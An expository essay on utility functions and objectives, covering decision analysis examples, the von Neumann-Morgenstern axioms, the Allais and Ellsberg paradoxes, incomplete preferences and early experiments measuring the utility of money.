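# Specifying Utility Functions and Objectives: From Decision Analysis to Automated Systems

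## What utility functions and objectives are

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for outcomes the chooser prefers. Decision theorists use these numbers when the outcome of a choice is uncertain. They multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and recommend the option with the largest total. An objective is something a decision maker wants more of or less of, such as safety or low cost. Objectives identify which features of an outcome matter, and the utility function specifies how much they matter. Business planners, doctors and engineers use this method, and much software now uses utilities or closely related quantities that engineers call rewards and costs.

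### A robot with two routes

Poole and Mackworth (2023) give an example small enough to work by hand in *One-Off Decisions*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. A delivery robot has to fetch the mail and can take a short route or a long one. On the short route, it may slip off course and fall down the stairs. The long route is much slower, but a fall is much less likely.

A decision problem of this kind has four parts. The options are what the chooser can pick, here the two routes. The outcomes are what may happen afterwards, described in as much detail as the chooser cares about. The robot has four possible outcomes, because it can fall or not fall on either route. The third part is the probability of each outcome under each option. Poole and Mackworth put the chance of a fall at 0.2 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one. Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for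 an option described as a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The last part is the chooser's preferences among the outcomes, which utilities represent.

Poole and Mackworth give the best outcome (a quick trip with no damage) a utility of 100 and the worst (a fall on the long way, which leaves the robot both late and broken) a utility of 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, such as a slow, safe trip, the chooser compares getting it for certain with a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The gamble is better if *p* is close to 1, and the certain outcome is better if *p* is close to 0. The value of *p* at which the chooser is indifferent between the two is the indifference probability, and the outcome's utility is 100 times that value. Poole and Mackworth give the slow, safe trip a utility of 80, which means it is exactly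 as good as an 80% chance of the best outcome with a 20% chance of the worst. They give a fall on the short way a utility of 3.

| Route | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Quick, no damage | 0.80 | 100 | 80.0 |
| Short | Fall | 0.20 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Long | Slow, no damage | 0.99 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Long | Slow, and a fall | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0 |

The short way has an expected utility of 80.6 and the long way has 79.2, so the robot should take the short way, even with its one-in-five chance of the stairs.

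*Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) interprets this average in a way that helps explain why it should guide a choice. Each outcome in the table is replaced by a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, chosen so that the chooser finds the gamble and the outcome equally good. Each route then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its expected utility is the chance of the best one. The short way is as good as an 80.6% chance of a quick, safe trip and the long way is as good as a 79.2% chance, so the short way is better. The replacement is legitimate only for preferences that meet the axioms John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944.

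A small change in one utility can change which route is best, even if the probabilities stay the same. Suppose the robot's owner thinks again about repair bills and raises the utility of a slow, safe trip from 80 to 82. The long way then scores 0.99 × 82, or about 81.2, and beats the short way. The best route switches when that utility reaches roughly 81.4. Few people could say with confidence whether their own indifference probability is 0.80 or 0.82, so few could be sure which route is right. But near the switching point the owner values the two routes almost equally, so choosing the wrong one loses little.

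Larger differences in taste matter more. Poole and Mackworth also let the robot wear pads, which add weight and soften a fall but do not prevent one. On their utilities, pads take 5 points off a quick, safe trip and add 32 to a fall on the short way. If the chance of a fall is one in five, the best plan is the short way with pads, which has an expected utility of 83. *CS 486/686 Decision Networks*, Li and Gao's class exercise about the same robot, uses a scale from 0 to 10, on which pads take 2 points off a safe trip and add 2 to a fall. With those numbers pads are never worth wearing, and the robot should go the short way if the chance of a fall is at most two in five and the long way if it is higher. At one in five, both exercises send the robot the short way, but only Poole and Mackworth's has it wear pads. The answers differ because the utilities describe owners who want different things,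 not because either exercise contains an error.

### Objectives, attributes, and means to an end

The robot's utilities reflect two main objectives, getting the mail quickly and avoiding damage. Measuring how well an outcome meets an objective requires a scale, which decision analysts call an attribute. The attribute might be minutes for speed and the repair bill for damage. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people typically put too little thought into choosing attributes. They say an attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and they sort attributes into natural, proxy and constructed ones. Minutes are a natural attribute of speed. The number of falls would be a proxy for damage. It is easy to record, but a fall that scuffs a wheel counts the same as one that wrecks a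 motor. A constructed attribute is a scale someone creates for the purpose, such as one with three levels for no damage, moderate damage and severe damage.

Staying on course is a means of avoiding damage rather than a third objective. Straying a few inches matters only because the robot could end up on the stairs. The distinction matters because an evaluation that scores both a means and its end counts the same effect twice. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of a pipeline. Fewer operating accidents matter because they lead to fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more hours of operation, so an analyst who scores both accidents and deaths counts the deaths twice.

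The same mistake could also make the robot switch from the short way to the long way. Suppose a designer's utilities already include the damage from a fall, but the designer subtracts ten more points whenever the robot slips off course and falls. The short way drops to 78.6 and the long way only to 79.1, so the robot takes the long way because the designer counted the damage twice.

Whether something is a means or an end depends on the person. Abbas gives the example of a house buyer who cares about total cost, which includes maintenance. If two houses have the same total cost and are otherwise alike, this buyer has no reason to prefer the one with cheaper maintenance. A buyer who would take pride in low maintenance costs and enjoy telling friends about them does have a reason, so for that buyer maintenance cost is an attribute in its own right.

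Objectives can also be missing. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite research in which firms often considered too few criteria when they evaluated strategic options. The robot example also has no term for a person on the stairs when the robot comes down them. An objective that nobody listed gets no weight, and the calculation doesn't show that it is missing. Combining the listed objectives into one function is a separate problem with its own theory.

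### Race placings and temperatures

The placings in a race give only the order of the runners. First and second may have finished a fraction of a second apart or a minute apart. Such numbers are ordinal, which means you can replace them with any others that keep the same order.

The zero of a temperature scale and the size of its degree are matters of convention. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes both, since one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, but it preserves the ratios between temperature differences. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 18 and 9 degrees. But it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10, because those temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. A scale that is fixed except for its zero and its unit is cardinal. Friedman uses the comparison with temperature in *In Defense of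 Cardinal Utility* to answer critics who think that a free choice of zero and unit disqualifies utility as a measurement. He replies that physicists manage well enough with temperature.

Utilities that come from indifference probabilities are cardinal in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must be 4. Two of the numbers can be chosen freely, and the traveller's preferences then fix the rest.

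### Value functions and utility functions

Many decisions involve no uncertainty worth modelling, so a ranking of outcomes is enough. A value function provides this ranking by assigning a number to each certain outcome. Such numbers are often already available, but averaging them when outcomes are uncertain can lead to the wrong choice, as the next table shows. The first column of numbers lists the robot's utilities, and the second lists ten times the square root of each.

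| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Quick, no damage | 100 | 100 |
| Slow, no damage | 80 | 89.4 |
| Fall on the short way | 3 | 17.3 |
| Fall on the long way | 0 | 0 |
| *Average for the short way* | *80.6* | *83.5* |
| *Average for the long way* | *79.2* | *88.5* |

Both sets of numbers rank the four outcomes in the same order, so they are interchangeable as value functions. But their averages lead to different choices of route, so at most one set can be this owner's utility function. Questions about sure outcomes can't show which, so it is necessary to ask about gambles or watch the owner take them.

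Some value functions represent strength of preference as well as order. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, discuss a young doctor who rates five cities where she might take a job: San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15, Ann Arbor 0. The differences between her ratings reflect how much better one city is for her than another, so moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago. Decision analysts call such a function measurable, and it is cardinal, like temperature. It is still not a utility function, because her ratings don't imply that she would swap Boston for a gamble with a 60% chance of San Francisco and a 40% chance of Ann Arbor. If she dislikes risk, she might well want much better odds.

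Smith and Dyer also report a long-standing suspicion that strength of preference has no clear meaning. The economist Mark Machina wrote in 1981 that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. A choice between gambles is at least something a person could make. The limited evidence supports keeping value functions and utility functions separate. For *An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes*, researchers constructed a measurable value function and a utility function for each participant in a decision that was not about money. The two functions differed, and an S-shaped curve gave the best conversion from one to the other.

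### Rewards and costs

Engineers often prefer to minimise a cost, which is the same as maximising a utility with the sign reversed. Dividing the robot's utilities by ten and then subtracting ten changes only the unit and the zero. The utilities become 0 for the quick, safe trip, −2 for the slow, safe one, −9.7 for a fall on the short way and −10 for a fall on the long way. Without the minus signs, these are costs. The expected cost is 1.94 for the short way and 2.08 for the long way, so the short way is still the better choice.

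Unlike the robot's table, a reward function gives a system a number at each step, and the system tries to make the total large. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe one way to connect rewards to utilities, which is to set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changes the utility of everything so far. The total reward then tracks the utility of the whole trip, although the reward for a step can depend on that step alone only if preferences meet a further condition. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Like utilities, rewards get their meaning from the preferences they represent, which for rewards are preferences among ways of acting.

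When a system collects several kinds of reward on each trip, say one for speed and one for avoiding damage, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the utility function to each trip and average the results, or to average the rewards across trips first and then apply the function. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) notes that the two procedures agree if the utility function is linear but can lead to different behaviour otherwise. An owner who can tolerate a dent but not a wreck should be wary of averaging first, because one wreck in five trips averages out to roughly a dent per trip.

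### Whose preferences, how obtained, and what the numbers mean

Three questions apply to any set of utilities, rewards or costs that somebody proposes to act on.

A utility function may express the preferences of someone other than the agent that acts on it. A robot in one textbook example has no preferences of its own, and its utilities are those of a fictional owner. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Reliable Message Delivery*, Chu and Halpern imagine a woman who regularly sends her assistant to meet an unpunctual client. Instead of fixing a waiting time, she can tell the assistant her utility function and let the assistant decide how long to wait. Chu and Halpern remark that it is a small step from an assistant to a computer program. There may be several people whose preferences such a program could use. Poole and Mackworth give the example of aircraft maintenance, where a passenger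 may hope that the engineers' utility function puts safety first, but the one in use often maximises the company's profit and treats accidents as a cost.

The numbers in a utility function can come from elicitation, which means either asking people questions or inferring utilities from the choices they make. A designer may also just write down plausible numbers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes the result is a proxy for the designer's true preferences over outcomes, which it considers too complex to write down exactly.

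The numbers in a utility function can be read as an order of preference, a strength of preference, or a disposition to take some gambles and refuse others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some economists identify preference with a pattern of choices, while a larger number of philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgment that explains those choices. Under either view, comparing utilities between people requires further assumptions. For example, two travellers may both place Bangkok three-quarters of the way up a scale from Amsterdam, their least preferred destination, to Cardiff, their most preferred, even though one longs to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

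## Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and the dispute over measurable utility

Economists built their theories on utility from the 1870s onwards, but by the 1930s the leading theorists of consumer demand had stopped trying to measure it. The founders of the utility approach, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras, thought that measuring something meant counting units of it, as with length, but nobody had found a satisfactory unit of utility. Moscati (2011), in *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, argues that they kept this view of measurement even though it did not fit their own economic practice.

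Vilfredo Pareto, an Italian economist, showed how to do without one. He started from preferences and treated utility as a convenient summary of them, so any numbers in the right order would do. Lenfant writes in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Utility Measurement* that Pareto even suggested the person could "disappear" once an economist had observed enough of their choices. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen took up this ordinalist position in Britain. It was enough for the theory of demand, because predicting what a shopper will buy at given prices requires knowing only how the shopper ranks baskets of goods.

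Pareto also supposed, less consistently, that people can compare changes, for example by judging that the move from A to B is a bigger improvement than the move from B to C. In 1936 Franz Alt gave axioms under which such comparisons determine utility except for the choice of zero and unit. But demand theory did not need these comparisons, and ordinary purchases do not reveal them.

### Four axioms

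In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern obtained the same kind of scale from choices between gambles. They needed it for their theory of games, in which a player may do best to pick a move at random. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, points out that their proof first appeared in the second edition of their book, in 1947, and that the independence condition in most modern versions of the theorem came from their followers. The table gives a modern version. P, Q and R are lotteries, P ≿ Q means that P is at least as good as Q, and P ≻ Q means that P is better. The lottery αP + (1−α)R yields P with probability α and R otherwise.

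| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the chooser finds one better or finds them equally good. | P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P |
| Transitivity | If P is at least as good as Q, and Q as R, then P is at least as good as R. | If P ≿ Q and Q ≿ R, then P ≿ R |
| Continuity | If Q lies between P and R, one mixture of P and R is better than Q and another is worse. | If P ≻ Q ≻ R, then αP + (1−α)R ≻ Q ≻ βP + (1−β)R for some α and β strictly between 0 and 1 |
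| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. | For any α strictly between 0 and 1, P ≿ Q exactly when αP + (1−α)R ≿ αQ + (1−α)R |

The theorem is that preferences meet these axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes makes P ≿ Q equivalent to

Σ P(x)u(x) ≥ Σ Q(x)u(x),

where P(x) is the probability of outcome x under lottery P. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit.

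Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. A person who would not accept any risk of death to gain a dollar violates it, though people do risk death by crossing busy roads for things worth less than a dollar. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, call independence the most important innovation among the axioms. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, and a coin toss will decide whether they go away at all. Independence requires them to prefer "Rome if heads, home if tails" to "Oslo if heads, home if tails", because the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then they would rather be in Rome.

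Using this notation also implicitly assumes that a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances, so that a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a car is the same as a 25% chance of the car. Mongin lists this assumption separately, as the principle of compound lotteries, because people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as equivalent.

### The proof as a recipe

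A woman who prefers more money to less might face gambles with prizes of $0, $250, $500 and $1,000. We can assign a utility of 1 to $1,000 and 0 to $0.

We next find her indifference probability *p* for each prize between $0 and $1,000, as with the robot's slow, safe trip. Continuity guarantees that such a value exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one. Raising *p* from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, moves a tenth of the probability from $0 to $1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, so she must prefer the new lottery. If she is indifferent at 0.70 for the $500 and at 0.45 for the $250, these probabilities are the utilities of the two prizes.

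Now let her choose between two gambles. Gamble A gives an even chance of $250 or $500, and gamble B gives a 55% chance of $1,000 and otherwise nothing. In gamble A, replace the $500 with a 70% chance of $1,000 and the $250 with a 45% chance of $1,000. By independence neither replacement makes the gamble better or worse, since each one swaps a part of it for something equally good. The result is a two-stage gamble, and by the principle of compound lotteries it is equivalent to a single gamble with a chance of $1,000 of

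0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.575.

That is higher than gamble B's 0.55, so she prefers A, even though B pays $550 on average and A only $375. The sum on the left is the expected utility of A. The same steps work for any lottery over these prizes, so she ranks them all by expected utility. The converse is easier to prove, since anyone who ranks lotteries by a weighted average of fixed numbers meets all four axioms.

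To see why the utilities are unique up to zero and unit, suppose that a second function v also ranks her lotteries correctly by its averages. She is indifferent between a prize x and a gamble with a chance u(x) of $1,000, so v has to give the two the same score:

v(x) = u(x)·v($1,000) + (1 − u(x))·v($0) = v($0) + [v($1,000) − v($0)]·u(x).

The values v assigns to the best and worst prizes determine all its other values. If v assigns 20 to $0 and 220 to $1,000, it must assign 110 to $250 and 160 to $500. Gamble A then scores 135 and B scores 130, so v correctly ranks A above B.

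### Can utility be measured beyond order?

Over the next decade, economists arguing about the theorem conflated three questions: whether utility can be measured or only ranked, what the numbers measure if it can be measured, and where the probabilities come from.

On the first, Lenfant reports that the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage welcomed the new utility, while William Baumol and Paul Samuelson were hostile to it. Samuelson at first thought the independence axiom arbitrary, but accepted it after Savage restated it in a form that convinced him.

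The theorem refutes less of ordinalism than it seems to. The woman's two gambles score 0.575 and 0.55, and the cubes of those numbers, about 0.19 and 0.17, rank the gambles just as well. As scores for whole lotteries, expected utilities are therefore still only ordinal. The utilities of the prizes are cardinal because the theorist chooses to score a lottery by averaging them, and very few sets of numbers rank lotteries correctly when averaged. Averaging is a convention, but a useful one, because the theorist can then use a few answers about simple gambles to predict choices among complicated ones.

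By the mid-1950s most participants in the dispute held roughly the view that the psychologist Stanley Stevens had argued for in the 1940s, that measuring means assigning numbers by a consistent rule and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. The economist Robert Strotz wrote in 1953 that "measurement is always invented and never discovered". Herfeld's *What We Learn and Do Not Learn from Ivan Moscati's Historical Account* describes the result as a change in what "ordinal" and "cardinal" meant. Economists had used the words for a property of utility itself, and now used them for two ways of assigning numbers. On that understanding, utility can be measured as more than a ranking for anyone whose choices between gambles fit the axioms, and experimenters could test in a laboratory whether people's choices do fit them.

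### What does the number measure?

On the woman's scale, the first $250 adds 0.45 and the second adds 0.25, so the first adds 1.8 times as much. Changing the scale's zero and unit does not affect that ratio, but the ratio does not necessarily mean that the first $250 would give her 1.8 times as much satisfaction.

In 1954 Daniel Ellsberg published an article that separated the two ideas. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit him as the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used utility. Jevons and his successors had used it to analyse choices between sure things, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from choices between risky ones. Ellsberg held that a quantity is whatever a particular operation measures. On this reading, the figure of 1.8 means that the woman would exchange a sure $250 for a gamble between $500 and nothing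 only if the odds of winning were at least 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance.

Maurice Allais, a French economist, wanted utility to keep its older meaning as a measure of strength of preference. In a 1952 questionnaire, he asked people whether their preference for inheriting 10 million francs over nothing was stronger than their preference for 150 million over 10 million. Mongin explains that Allais denied that the answers could be inferred from choices between gambles using the expected utility formula. Allais also thought that the formula made sense only if its numbers measured strength of preference among sure outcomes. Some defenders of the theorem replied that it involved no such strengths. Friedman and Savage came to treat the utility function as an instrument, justified if people choose as if they were maximising its average.

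The proof favours Ellsberg's reading. Its only inputs are preferences between lotteries, so it cannot support conclusions about satisfaction without a further assumption connecting the two. For the same reason, it provides no way to compare this woman's 0.70 with anyone else's. On this narrow reading, though, the number only encodes bets, so a doctor or planner cannot determine from it alone how much better off someone would be.

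### Strength of preference without gambles

Decision analysts later developed a separate theory of strength of preference. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) derives a cardinal scale, like the young doctor's ratings of five cities, from differences in preference between sure outcomes.

An analyst can build the scale by asking for midpoints. Suppose the woman with the money gambles says that going from nothing to $500 would improve her life exactly as much as going from $500 to $1,000. Her value for $500 is then 0.5, but her utility for it is still 0.70, because she will not give up a sure $500 for less than a 70% chance of $1,000. The difference between the two numbers measures how much she dislikes risk itself.

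A second woman gives the same answers about gambles but says that $500 would give her seven-tenths of the improvement that $1,000 would. Her value and utility for $500 are both 0.70, so her apparent caution comes entirely from the declining worth of extra money to her. The two women would make the same choices between any money gambles. A charity that wanted to know how much a $500 grant would improve each woman's life, in her own judgment, would therefore have to ask about strength of preference.

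Not everyone thinks the distinction between value and utility functions is worth making. *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions* (Klimack, 2002) reviews the disagreement. Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards argued in 1986 that no real choice is free of risk, that diminishing value or regret can explain most caution, and that the errors people make when answering questions are larger than any difference between the two functions. Contrary to the last claim, the errors in Klimack's data on military decisions were significantly smaller than the differences between value and utility, which supports keeping the distinction, at least for decisions like those.

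*Preference intensity measurement* (1989) blames inadequate methods of measurement for much of the sixty-year controversy over whether strength of preference has a clear meaning. It proposes that a good method should let people's actual choices confirm what they report.

Analysts often rely on strength of preference without noticing. Smith and Dyer imagine a patient who values a life at its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, times the square root of its length in years. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway in improvement between 0.2 and 1, the patient naturally says 0.6. But the standard method of building a value function by adding up separate scores defines the midpoint through trade-offs, as the quality m for which the patient, starting with 50 years each time, would give up as many years to go from 0.2 to m as to go from m to 1. Here m is the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, and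 the patient would give up 40 years for each step. An analyst who uses 0.6 in a formula that needs the trade-off midpoint can rank the patient's options wrongly.

### Given and personal probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, as they are for a roulette wheel, but most decisions come without them. Schmeidler and Wakker describe a market trader who can order 50 portions of ice cream at $1 each and sell them at $2 each. In good weather the trader makes $50, and in bad weather the ice cream spoils and the trader loses $50. If the trader assigns a utility of 1 to the gain, 0 to the loss and 0.6 to not ordering, then ordering is worthwhile when the chance of good weather is above 0.6, but that chance is not given.

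By 1931, Frank Ramsey in Britain and Bruno de Finetti in Italy had each proposed that a person's choices reveal their probabilities too. If the trader would rather win $100 on good weather than win $100 on drawing one of 50 marked tickets out of 100, the trader's probability for good weather is above one half. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage turned this idea into a complete theory, in which a person chooses between acts that each specify what will happen in every possible state of the world. Savage proved that if the person's preferences between acts meet seven postulates, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, with a single set of personal probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

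Savage's method requires the chooser to have preferences among acts that nobody can perform. In one of Schmeidler and Wakker's examples, which has three available acts, four consequences and eight states, the chooser must have preferences among all 65,536 ways of assigning consequences to states, 65,533 of which are impossible to perform. The method also assumes that a consequence is equally desirable in every state, which fails when, for example, a family's income matters more after its main earner has died.

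In Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black. Most would also rather win $100 on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the reverse, so no set of probabilities fits both. Ellsberg tried the problem on leading decision theorists. According to Moscati and Zappia, those who kept their choices after seeing the conflict included Savage himself. Expected utility cannot be calculated for such a person, because it requires a single set of probabilities to weight the utilities.

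### Allais's choices and Savage's reply

In the best-known challenge to the theory, the probabilities are given. Allais put it to Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in May 1952. In Allais's published version, the first choice is between 100 million francs for certain (then worth about $285,000) and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million.

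Many people, as Savage did, take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the chance of 500 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both choices. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of 500 million at 1, and let x be the utility of 100 million. The first choice requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, which simplifies to 0.11x > 0.10. The second requires 0.11x < 0.10.

Savage replied by picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets and prizes in dollars. This picture also shows which axiom is at fault.

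| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, certain prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, gamble | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Second choice, smaller prize | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Second choice, larger prize | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Within each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On the other eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. Independence therefore requires the same answer to both, and so does the corresponding postulate in Savage's own theory, which he based on his sure-thing principle. He illustrated it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. The businessman should then buy it without waiting for the result.

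Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how Savage changed his mind. He set aside tickets 12 to 100, where his choice would make no difference, and asked himself whether he would give up a sure $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his first answer and reversed the second. "I have corrected an error", he wrote, though he admitted his original choices still attracted him.

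Dietrich and colleagues find Savage's reasoning coherent. His reasoning does not show that everyone who makes Allais's choices is in error, because Savage corrected himself by his own standards after viewing the problem in a way he found compelling. Someone who looks at the table and still wants the certain prize has not miscalculated. Allais thought such a person could be perfectly rational, and Mongin shows that Allais meant his example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, rather than as a prediction about ordinary people.

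Five studies published between 1968 and 1979 found that between 27% and 61% of participants violated expected utility on problems of this kind. The highest figure came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had chosen their prizes and probabilities carefully, and Mongin considers 27% to 42% more representative. Klimack reports that Tversky and Kahneman also found that most people choose consistently when the problem is presented in two stages. This gives Savage some support, since people seem to follow the principle once they can see its structure, but it also means that an interviewer can get either pattern by choosing the wording. Savage cannot dismiss such results entirely, because he addressed his theory to real people and asked whether they would want to conform to it. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further and concludes that Savage's argument depends on assumptions that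 experiments have refuted.

A defender of expected utility can also say that the outcomes were badly described. Winning nothing after turning down a certain fortune may feel much worse than winning nothing on a long shot. If the first outcome has a utility of −0.5 instead of 0, and 100 million francs has a utility of 0.90, then the certain prize scores 0.90 against 0.896 for the gamble, and in the second choice the larger prize scores 0.10 against 0.099 for the smaller one. Both of Allais's choices now maximise expected utility. But an analyst who is free to redescribe outcomes after the fact can explain away any choice. Preventing this requires a specific check, such as finding out beforehand whether this person minds that kind of regret.

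### Is completeness too strong?

Completeness allows a chooser to find two options equally good, but not to be unable to compare them. Suppose an engineer must choose between a job abroad and a job near her ageing parents, and prefers neither. If she found them equally good, an extra $500 a year for the job abroad would make her prefer it. Many people in her position would still have no preference between the two jobs, even though they would rather have the job abroad with the raise than without it. Their preferences are incomplete, but they do not seem unreasonable.

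Savage's system excludes this case, because anyone who does not prefer one act to another must either prefer the second or be indifferent. He wanted decisions to determine preferences, without any appeal to introspection, and the engineer will have to take one job or the other. But her decision may not reveal a preference. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to a machine that learns from her choices, because she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Near-indifference produces the same reversals. To tell the two apart, one can improve one option slightly and see whether the reversals stop.

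Another defence of completeness is that gaps in a person's preferences expose her to losses. The engineer might swap the job abroad with the raise for the one near her parents, since she does not prefer either, and then swap that for the job abroad without the raise, which is plainly worse than what she started with. She can protect herself by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up, but then what she may choose depends on what she used to have. Many people would find that acceptable, and it is certainly a smaller concession than inventing a preference.

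A third reply is that completeness is something to work towards. Dietrich and colleagues note that Savage used both "finds" and "decides" to describe how his businessman concludes that he would buy the property. If a person can decide on a preference as well as discover one, a decision analyst's questions may help the engineer fill in the gaps in her preferences. This is a sensible aim for someone with a single large decision and time to think about it, but it does not justify an analyst filling in the gaps on her behalf.

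We can also drop completeness and keep most of the mathematics by representing the engineer with several utility functions at once. One might give the job abroad 0.60, the same job with the raise 0.61 and the job near her parents 0.40. Another might give them 0.40, 0.41 and 0.60. Both functions rank the job abroad higher with the raise than without it, so she prefers to have the raise. They rank the job abroad and the job near her parents in opposite orders, so she has no preference between those two. Ellsberg made a similar proposal for beliefs in his doctoral thesis, where he represented vague opinions by intervals of probability, which can overlap and so give only a partial order of events.

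### What a designer would measure

Suppose a designer is building a route planner for railway passengers. A slow train always takes 60 minutes. A fast one takes 30 minutes if a tight connection holds, which happens 65% of the time, and 90 minutes if it does not.

An ordinalist would ask passengers only to rank the three journey times. That would be enough if the connection never failed, but because it can, the planner cannot choose a train from the ranking alone. A designer who thinks of utility as satisfaction would record how passengers feel. Moscati, in *Measuring Utility*, mentions questionnaires, reports of momentary experience, physiological indices and even neuron firing rates as recent ways of doing this. Such data might show how much a missed connection upsets passengers, but to choose a train the planner would also need a rule for how much risk a passenger should bear for a pleasanter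 journey on average.

A designer who follows Dyer and Sarin would ask a passenger to compare improvements in journey time. Suppose the passenger says going from 90 minutes to 60 is worth as much to her as going from 60 to 30, which gives the 60-minute journey a value of 0.5. If the planner averages these values, the fast train wins with 0.65 against the slow train's 0.5. A designer who follows von Neumann and Morgenstern would ask her about gambles instead, and might learn that she would give up a certain 60-minute journey only for at least an 80% chance of a 30-minute one. The slow train then scores 0.80 and wins. The second set of numbers is the right one for a planner that has to choose trains for her.

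Asking each passenger about gambles takes time, so the designer may prefer to infer utilities from past journeys. Savage's question about probabilities then becomes a practical one, because the designer has to find out what the passenger believes as well as what she wants. In the records, this passenger usually takes the fast train. A designer who assumes that she knows the 65% figure will conclude that her utility for the 60-minute journey is below 0.65. In fact, she believes that the connection holds nine times out of ten, and her utility is still 0.80. A planner built on the designer's inference would keep sending her to a connection that she would refuse if she knew the odds.

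The designer would record incomplete preferences differently, letting passengers answer "I can't say" and having the planner show both trains when a passenger's possible utility functions disagree. Benavoli and colleagues would also give up continuity for one kind of instruction. They want an order to shut down to outrank any amount of success at the task. No ordinary utility scale can express that, because a large enough gain in the task, or a good enough chance of one, would outweigh the order.

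## Two experiments that measured the utility of money, 1949 and 1954

If a person maximises expected utility, a few choices between gambles are enough to determine some of their utilities, which can be used to predict other choices. Friedman and Savage pointed out in 1948 that this makes the theory testable. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, works through an example of the test they proposed. Suppose a man finds a sure $600 just as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $500. If his utility is 0 for $500 and 1 for $1,000, it must be 0.6 for $600. Suppose he also finds a sure $1,000 just as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of $10,000 and an 80% chance of $500. His utility for $10,000 must then be 5, because 0.2 × 5 = 1.

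These two answers imply a third. A 12% chance of $10,000 with an 88% chance of $500 has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, so he should find it exactly as good as the sure $600. If he clearly prefers one to the other, no utility function fits all his answers.

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician at Harvard who had worked with Friedman and Savage during the war, wanted to "measure utility in real people to see what would happen". He discussed the design with Friedman and Savage by letter. He and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran the experiment from February to May 1949.

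### Poker dice at Harvard

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, reported on fifteen subjects, ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Each subject received a dollar at the start of a session and gambled with it. The experimenters showed him a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431 (a pair), and the prize for beating it. He could refuse the bet or roll five dice. If he beat the hand, he won the prize; otherwise, he lost five cents. The experimenters told him the true odds for every hand.

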